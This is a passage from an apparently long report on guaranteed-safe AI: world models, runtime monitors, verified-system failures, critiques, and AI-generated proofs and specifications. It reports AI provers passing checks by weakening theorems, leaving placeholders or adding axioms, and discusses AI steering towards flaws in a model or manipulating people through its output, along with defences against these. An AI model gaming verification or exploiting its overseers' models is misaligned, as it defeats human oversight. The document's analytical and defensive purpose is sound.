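Part of the evidence for a model can come from proof, if a more detailed model already exists. A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that provably allows everything the detailed one can do. Dalrymple and colleagues define it with three functions. The detailed model's dynamics f take a state one step forward, the abstraction a turns a detailed state into the simple states that match it, and g takes a simple state one step forward. The condition is

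f, then a ⪯ a, then g

Any result we can get by running the detailed model for one step and then simplifying must also be possible if we simplify first and then run the simple model.

Suppose a detailed model of the tank includes the pressure in the water mains. The inflow is 1.4 centimetres per second while the neighbours' taps are open and 1.9 while they are shut. The simple model leaves out the neighbours and allows any inflow from 0 to 2. Starting from 100 centimetres, the detailed model gives 101.4 or 101.9 after a second, and the simple model allows anything from 100 to 102. If this works from every state, the proof that the tank never overflows carries over to the detailed model. If the detailed model also contains a pump that briefly raises the inflow to 2.3, the attempt to prove soundness fails and reveals the problem. (For this example g has to return a set of distributions, although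 Dalrymple and colleagues give it only one.)

The detailed model still has to match reality, but the evidence for it may be much better, because water engineers have long measured pressure in pipes. Many useful simplifications have no such proof. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the developers replaced it in the simulation with three extra springs. The robot can beat most humans, but nobody has certified a limit on the error that the springs introduce.

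The most ambitious plan is to prove that each model follows from a more detailed one, down to the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. They concede that physics isn't enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, so people have to collect those facts and may get them wrong.

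### Monitors that detect a wrong model

A system can also check part of its model while it runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from safety proofs, and its main example is a water tank. At least once every T seconds, the controller measures the water level x and sets the flow f, which is positive to fill the tank and negative to drain it. The level then changes at the rate f. If the rim is at height m, the controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/T. The water can then rise no higher than the rim before the next decision, so the tank never overflows.

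Write x⁺ for the level at the next measurement and t for the time that has passed. From the model, a theorem prover derives this condition:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T, x⁺ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T

It also proves that whenever the condition holds, the model could have moved from x to x⁺, so the safety proof covers that step. The hard reasoning happens in advance, so the running system only has to put numbers into a formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time.

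Suppose the rim is at 200 centimetres, the water is at 196 and T is 2 seconds. The controller may choose a flow of up to 2 centimetres per second. If it chooses 2 and the level is 198 a second later, the model fits. If the level is 199, the extra centimetre has no explanation in the model and the proof no longer applies. (A practical monitor allows some slack for small effects that the model ignores.) Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors:

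- The *controller monitor* checks each command before the system carries it out, and replaces an unsafe flow with a safe one. The controller itself can therefore be unverified.
- The *model monitor* compares each new measurement with the previous one, as in the example.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether a command stays safe if the physics differs from the model by a limited amount. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.25, it permits at most 1.75 at a level of 196.

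A simpler monitor that reacts only when the water passes the rim would react too late. The Simplex monitors used with neural networks react earlier. Unlike them, ModelPlex monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model, including the physics, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019).

When a monitor reports a violation, the system must switch to a fail-safe action, and the proof that this action works also depends on assumptions. Mitsch and Platzer assume that the real physics stays within a known distance of the model. Without this limit, anything could happen between two measurements, and the best the system can do is react as early as possible. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a monitor detects a violation of the physical model only through its effects, so the fallback may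 start after the trouble has begun.

The tank from the earlier sections shows how little time a monitor may have to detect a fault. Suppose the valve takes 10 seconds to close instead of 3. The water can be almost at 187 centimetres when the controller sends the shut command, and it can reach the rim six and a half seconds later. The level sensor can be off by 5 centimetres, so it may then read 195. The model allows a true level of up to 193, which the sensor could report as 198. A reading of 195 is therefore consistent with the model, and the tank can overflow before the monitor has any evidence of a fault.

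A sensor on the valve itself would reveal the fault after 3 seconds, while the water was still below 193. Repeating the shut command would be useless, because it relies on the valve that has just failed. A second valve that closes within 3 seconds could stop the water below 199. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend backup systems whose world models make weaker assumptions. The second valve should also have a separate power supply.

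Monitors are programs and can contain bugs. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the proof from the model to the executable controller and its monitors, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The safety of the whole system then depends mainly on whether the model of the physical environment is faithful, which the monitors check during operation. Monitors of this kind cannot check whether the specification is right.

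### Where verified systems have failed

Ordinary software provides evidence about which assumptions fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study still found 16 bugs.

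| Location | Bugs | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Shim layer*, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | Servers crash, hang or return wrong data |
| Specification | 2 | A wrong program can pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools report success without a proof, or don't run |

Most of the 11 shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't. It also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Another proof did not cover memory use, and the code generated from the verified program ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000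 requests behind.

The specification bugs were harder to notice because they caused no visible failure. IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that discards duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew this and that their definition of correctness didn't include the requirement. A user who assumed the proof covered it would have been mistaken.

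The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build program report success whenever the theorem prover crashed, even if the code asserted something false. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet crashed because it was packaged with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, and none of the 16 bugs they found was in the verified protocols. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many users, while the verified ones were research prototypes. But it suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered, and that the remaining danger was at the boundary of what they covered. The interfaces that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

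This makes some inexpensive checks worthwhile for any safety proof:

- Ask the verifier to prove something false, and confirm that it refuses.
- Damage the system on purpose and run the verification again. If the proof for the braking car still succeeds after someone removes the safety filter, the specification is too weak.
- Test the assumptions directly, for example by dropping and duplicating messages.

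A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built on these ideas detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

The study did not look for hardware faults, which can invalidate a proof's guarantee even when the software has no mistakes. A program's semantics assumes that a value in memory changes only when a program writes to it. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to a different program. That second program can be proved correct and still compute with corrupted data. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware modules with their own proofs to prevent this and to reveal tampering, but those proofs would also depend on assumptions about what an attacker can physically do.

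### Objections to the world model

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly accept its logic but doubt that anyone can justify its assumptions. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the Perseverance lander's software fail on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

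In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a developer who uses a world model still has to convince others that it matches reality, and might do better to analyse the threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. This answers the objection that guaranteed-safe AI is unusual in needing assumptions. Moving the problem into explicit assumptions also makes it easier to check, because once "the valve closes within 3 seconds" is written down, an engineer can time the valve and a monitor can check the assumption.

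However, the reply doesn't show that the assumptions are true, and different methods rely on different assumptions. A road test assumes that the future will resemble the test, but it can expose a danger that nobody had thought of. A proof can cover cases that nobody tried, but only within its model. This is a reason to use both, and to keep testing even after a proof's assumptions have been written down.

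Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This reply is much weaker, because a system can carry out a plan by finding one path that works and correcting its course along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path that matters. Even if an AI system had a model good enough for a proof, people might be unable to extract or audit it.

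Dickson's most detailed example is a machine that synthesises DNA. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Obtaining the initial data would also be infeasible, since a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that a model only has to overapproximate the body, not simulate it. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

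Ammann is right that a proof doesn't need an exact simulation, but the virus test is sound only if the list of human proteins is complete and the calculation of each interaction is reliable. DNA can also do harm without infecting a human cell, for instance by encoding a crop disease. Ammann grants that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

Omohundro, who also co-wrote the GS AI paper, offers a better answer in a comment on Ammann's post. The machine would make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. The proof then has to show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, which is a problem about software and hardware. The board may still approve something dangerous, but its members don't have to turn their knowledge of biology into a formal model.

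### Objections about people and specifications

Models that allow a wide range of behaviour are much less useful for modelling people. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the model allows a reader to react to a message in any way, the verifier will reject almost every message because it might lead to harm. Ammann concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individuals do, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems. This settles much of the dispute in Dickson's favour, because Dickson says misinformation is one of the threats nobody can model.

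For an AI that might manipulate people through its output, Ammann suggests a different approach, in which the verifier requires a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, its choice among them could carry 10 bits.

Uniqueness also helps with errors in the world model. An AI that can choose among many approved plans might pick one that exploits a flaw in the model. If only one plan is acceptable, the flaw may still cause harm, but the AI can't steer towards it. But most practical tasks have many good solutions. A developer could ask for the cheapest delivery schedule, breaking ties alphabetically, but then someone has to prove that no cheaper schedule exists.

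Ammann replies that a specification does not have to formalise all human values, only state which conditions are unacceptable in a particular setting. This works well for a tank or a power grid, but less well when the specification uses a measurable substitute for what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute can track harm closely in normal conditions and stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it. If the tank's specification limited the sensor's reading instead of the water level, a controller could satisfy it by disconnecting the sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety need a formal goal of some kind. That is largely true, but a mistaken specification is especially dangerous in a proof because the result looks certain.

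Two objections rest on misunderstandings. The specification itself may involve probabilities, as Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson, who writes that advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI confirms Martinez Suñe's point. The guarantee also holds only while the world model is accurate, and run-time monitoring checks whether it still is. A commenter on Ammann's post missed this, calling such monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The name "guaranteed safe" probably encourages this confusion.

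Dickson's last objection is harder to answer. Even with a flawless proof about a machine, a buyer needs to know that the machine they receive is the one in the proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. If the AI is an internet service, the user can't inspect the machine at all. Hardware that reveals tampering would help, but somebody has to inspect that hardware first. Ammann suggests that developers could prove some properties without disclosing confidential details, but this would not show which computer is running the system. So Dickson is right that people will need physical inspections as well as proofs, though inspections are already normal for aircraft.

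### The dependability view

Bloomfield and Rushby, who approach the question from safety-critical systems engineering, call guaranteed-safe AI speculative. In their view, high confidence that a component has no faults requires a thorough understanding of how it works, which nobody has for neural networks. They would surround the AI with simpler systems that can stop it, some of them built and checked by conventional methods.

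Guaranteed-safe AI and Bloomfield and Rushby's approach disagree less than they seem to. Neither requires anyone to understand the network, and a gatekeeper that approves or rejects the network's actions is the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They also discuss guards that use a model of the world to enforce acceptable behaviour. Their main doubt is about perception, because a self-driving car's guard may itself need machine learning to perceive its surroundings. They suggest several layers of defence with different designs, so that one mistake is less likely to defeat them all.

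Bloomfield and Rushby also raise a problem for both approaches to proof. Many serious accidents happen even though every component meets its requirements, because the components interact in ways nobody expected. They list the crashes linked to the Boeing 737's MCAS software among accidents that involved such interactions. Often the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly and left out part of the organisation or society around it.

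The definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification. But designers who overlook an effect will leave it out of the model, and the proof will succeed without it. A monitor may also miss the effect if nobody thought to measure a quantity that would reveal it.

Engineers search for such omissions with *hazard analysis*. In one common method, they go through a system's outputs and ask what would happen if each were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also asking what would happen if an output were dishonest, biased or offensive. Engineers can then check each answer against the world model and the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even the best methods are imperfect and depend on the skill and experience of the people who use them.

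## Producing proofs and repeating them after a change

Engineers have to look for missing assumptions themselves, but they can leave more and more of the proving to AI. Whether they can rely on its proofs depends on the difference between finding a proof and checking one.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Finding a proof is a search that may fail, but a program can check a finished proof mechanically by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, an engineer may need months to find the invariant φ for a component's contract, after which two implications remain to be proved.

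It doesn't matter who found the invariant or how. An AI can guess it, and a wrong guess fails the check. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model tries again.

Nobody has to read the proof either. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, no human could check a proof that long, but the non-profit that develops Lean ran it through Lean's checker and declared full confidence in it a day later. The checker, called the *kernel*, is small enough for experts to examine. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

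The kernel still belongs to the trusted base. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in the summer of 2026 a kernel bug briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, to pass. An AI that tries millions of proofs may find such a bug sooner than a mathematician would, so at least two kernels should check proofs from an untrusted AI.

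An AI can also pass the check without proving what people asked for. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) warns that the AI may weaken the theorem, leave a gap marked with Lean's placeholder "sorry", or add a convenient axiom. The paper's tool prevents this by freezing the statement, rejecting files with placeholders, and allowing only axioms on a list. People still have to read the frozen statement and the definitions it uses.

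Test results don't have this advantage. If an untrusted AI reports that a car passed thousands of simulations, a regulator can confirm it only by running simulations again.

### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-carrying code*, a technique from the 1990s, lets a computer safely run software from strangers. It works in four steps:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may write only to its own memory.
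2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The computer works out, from the program it received, what the proof has to show.
4. It checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The supplier does the long search for a proof once, and each customer only runs the quick check. The third step protects against tampering. Suppose the tank's controller comes with a proof that it sends the shut command at any reading of 180 or more, and somebody changes the 180 to 198 in transit. The computer derives the statement to be proved from the altered program, so the statement is now false and the old proof fails.

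In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell proposed building this check into hardware, so that chips would run only software that comes with a proof. No authority would have to issue certificates, because each chip could check the proof itself. Some programs might also run only on chips that do this check. Each such program would give people another reason to buy the new chips, and Russell expects this network effect to make the transition fast.

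How much protection this gives depends on the rule the chips enforce. A program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a proof that it stays within its own memory holds whatever those numbers are. Chips that only enforced staying within memory would therefore run dangerous models as well as harmless ones. One of Russell's red lines is that an AI system must not break into other computers. To enforce that, the rule would have to cover what the system's messages do on those computers, which requires a world model.

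Run-time checks on an AI's actions can use the same division of labour. The AI that proposes an action could also supply the proof, so the gatekeeper would only have to check it.

### What AI has done to the cost

seL4, the core of an operating system, is the standard example of how much work proof takes. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

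Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents machine-checkable proofs about 123 open-source software libraries, which Claude wrote in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into theorems about all inputs within a limit. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries. A typical theorem states that the test program cannot crash with a memory error

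- on any input up to a set size,
- when it runs in a single thread,
- as statically linked code for a RISC-V processor in a simulated Linux environment.

The theorem doesn't show that the library gives correct answers. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass. The theorem doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls, programs with several threads, or the types of processor in most phones and laptops. It also covers inputs only up to a set size. One bug that Claude found, in an image decoder, appears only with almost 64 megabytes of input, so a proof for inputs up to 1 megabyte would have missed it.

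The seL4 proof establishes far more: the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. The 20 person-years and the effort per library are therefore not directly comparable. A typical new proof has about 600,000 lines, three times as many as the whole seL4 proof, and the new proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No human team could practically write proofs this long, but the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, checks them automatically. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

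Google DeepMind's verification of the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal is a closer match to seL4. Its theorems cover secrecy and authentication, including after an attacker has temporarily taken over a device. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof has about 6.5 million lines and relies on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. The proof is compositional at the lowest level, because it describes the basic cryptographic operations by contracts and assumes that those contracts hold.

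DeepMind verified part of the Signal protocol in four weeks, but UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that it didn't disclose what it spent, and that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code sped up the work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The original took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, but the agents had a finished proof to start from. Verifying code with a clear specification clearly takes much less human work than it used to, though we can't calculate an exact ratio from these projects.

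### Which obligations become cheaper

Cheap proof helps with any obligation that consists of deduction.

| Approach | Obligation | Does cheap proof help? |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Define each component | Little, because somebody has to compare physical parts with their definitions |
| | Prove that the code implements the definition | Yes |
| | Prove each contract | Yes, unless the contract refers to something like pedestrians, which nobody can define formally |
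| | Match assumptions to guarantees | Yes |
| | Derive the system's property | Yes |
| World model | Cover every relevant effect | Only for deriving a simple model from a detailed one |
| | State what counts as failure | No |
| | Prove the verifier sound | Yes |
| | Run the verifier | Yes if it searches for a proof, no if it runs simulations |

Making proofs easier to produce helps the compositional approach more, because more of its work is deduction. But it doesn't show that the approach's assumption about the environment is true.

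Even if proofs took no effort to produce, they would not directly raise the braking car's bound of 94.59%, which reflects failures in simulation and a guess about the brakes. They could help indirectly by letting engineers prove a finer contract that tolerates larger errors while the car ahead is far away. More simulated runs would then count as passes.

### Specifications written by machines

In Anthropic's bug-finding experiments, a model writing proofs found more bugs when it was given the rule to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 known bugs, each of which violates a rule the software should follow. Claude Mythos 5 wrote informal correctness proofs, without a proof checker. It found all 21 bugs when researchers supplied the rule, but only 8 when it had to infer the rule from the code.

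Newer models are better at inferring such rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of the improvement, because recent models recalled most of the bugs that had been public since 2024 or earlier. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model knew about.

When an AI writes the specification as well as the proof, the proof checker can't detect a mistake in the specification. Some theorems are *vacuous*, meaning they hold only because their assumptions can never be true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a study by Cornish and colleagues. An AI had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) It declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The theorem is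 therefore vacuous, and a prover can derive 51 or any other answer. Cornish and colleagues found silent changes of this kind in all the specially trained models they tested, and most of all in those that were best at formalising true statements.

A specification can also describe the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep several servers consistent. The specification passed every check, but it essentially described Raft as presented in the original paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. In the researchers' benchmark, SysMoBench, specifications by leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

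Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, cite similar results from other benchmarks. One agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean; 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, AI-written specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models used as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

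Several checks catch such mistakes:

- Ask for an example that satisfies the assumptions. Nobody can supply a natural number x with 3ˣ = 5.
- Try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. If both proofs succeed, the assumptions contradict each other.
- Put a known bug back. DeepMind did this with two old bugs in Signal's code, and both times its system proved the faulty version insecure.
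- Run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.
- Have experts read the specification, as DeepMind did with every one in the Signal project.

Zheng and colleagues add that engineers should be able to trace each generated specification back to a system requirement. Proving that code matches its model is better than comparing the two on sample inputs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proving a property of a model of the company's balance checks, and later proving that the C++ function is equivalent to the model.

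People make these mistakes too. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, an error in the trusted base weakened one theorem, but Claude still proved the stronger version from the company's paper. Succinct found most of the problems only after it built a tool that made the proof easier to review.

People who only want to find bugs can tolerate a poor specification, because a false alarm wastes only a little of their time. A safety claim needs a better specification, because no alarm will warn them if the specification is too weak.

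### What to redo after a change

Developers retrain networks, replace sensors and move systems to new places, and any of these changes can invalidate a proof. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping contracts under version control and updating them along with the model, the training data and the conditions of use. The amount of work this takes depends on the approach and the change.

| Change | Compositional proof | World-model proof |
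|---|---|---|
| Retrained component | Prove or test its contract again, and keep the rest if it holds | Run the verifier again on the old world model |
| New sensor | Define the sensor, test it against the definition and prove its contract | Change the world model, test the new part against reality and run the verifier again |
| Changed environment | Keep every contract whose assumption still holds, replace the others and derive the system's property again | Change the world model, test it against reality and run the verifier again |
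| Revised specification | Derive the new property from the old guarantees, or strengthen the contracts if that fails | Add any missing effects to the world model and run the verifier again |

If the old assumptions already cover the new environment, neither proof needs to change. For example, a proof about a tank with inflows up to 2 centimetres per second still holds if the maximum inflow falls to 1.8 centimetres per second.

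When a part changes, its contract limits the new proof work to that part only if the contract leaves room for the change. Under their contract, the tank's sensor and controller must send the shut command before the water reaches 187 centimetres. Suppose a retrained controller sends it at readings of 185 or more instead of 180. The command may now come when the water is almost at 192, so the contract fails, although the water still stops below 198. Engineers have to rewrite the contract and repeat the derivation for the whole tank. If the contract had said "before 194", the highest limit that is still safe, the new controller would have met it and the rest of the proof would not have needed to change.

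But the looser contract is worse when the environment changes. Suppose the tank keeps its original controller and the inflow rises to 3 centimetres per second. The controller sends the command before the water reaches 188 centimetres, and the water rises by at most 9 more while the valve closes, so it stops below 197. The looser contract guarantees only that the controller sends the command before 194, so engineers can prove only that the water stops below 203, and the proof fails even though the tank is safe. Engineers should therefore put the looser number in the contract and keep a record of the tighter one. A verifier that analyses the whole system against a world model avoids this choice, but it must repeat the whole calculation after every change.

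Contracts don't confine a change to one part if the evidence for other parts depended on the old version of it. For example, the controller that fills the tank in short bursts changed the valve's failure rate, although nobody touched the valve. Similarly, retraining a network can change the meaning of the learned vectors it passes to a second network, and developers then have to test the second network again and probably retrain it. In the braking car, the proof for dry weather behind wide cars would still hold after the camera was retrained, but developers would have to rerun every simulation of other conditions.

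If only the policy has changed, rerunning the verifier on the old world model is enough to update the proof. For the tank, a new neural network means checking another 201 readings. With a verified filter, even this is unnecessary. However, as with the planner and the icy bridge, a new policy may lead the system into situations where nobody has compared the model with reality. The new proof would still be valid for the model, but the existing evidence that the model is accurate would not cover those situations.

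Repeating a statistical test also raises the chance that a version that misses the safety target will eventually pass. At 95% confidence, each such version has up to a 5% chance of passing. If developers keep retraining and test 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. As with the vehicle's twenty contracts, each test therefore needs a higher confidence level. A sound verifier doesn't have this problem, however often developers run it.

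AI also makes it easier to repeat proofs about code. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude fixed bugs it had found in the open-source libraries and then wrote new proofs for the corrected software. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) instead uses agents to search for a faster program and a proof that it is equivalent to the old one. Anything already proved about the old program's results then holds for the new one too, and nobody has to revise the specification. Proving equivalence doesn't work for a retrained network, because developers retrain a network to change its behaviour.
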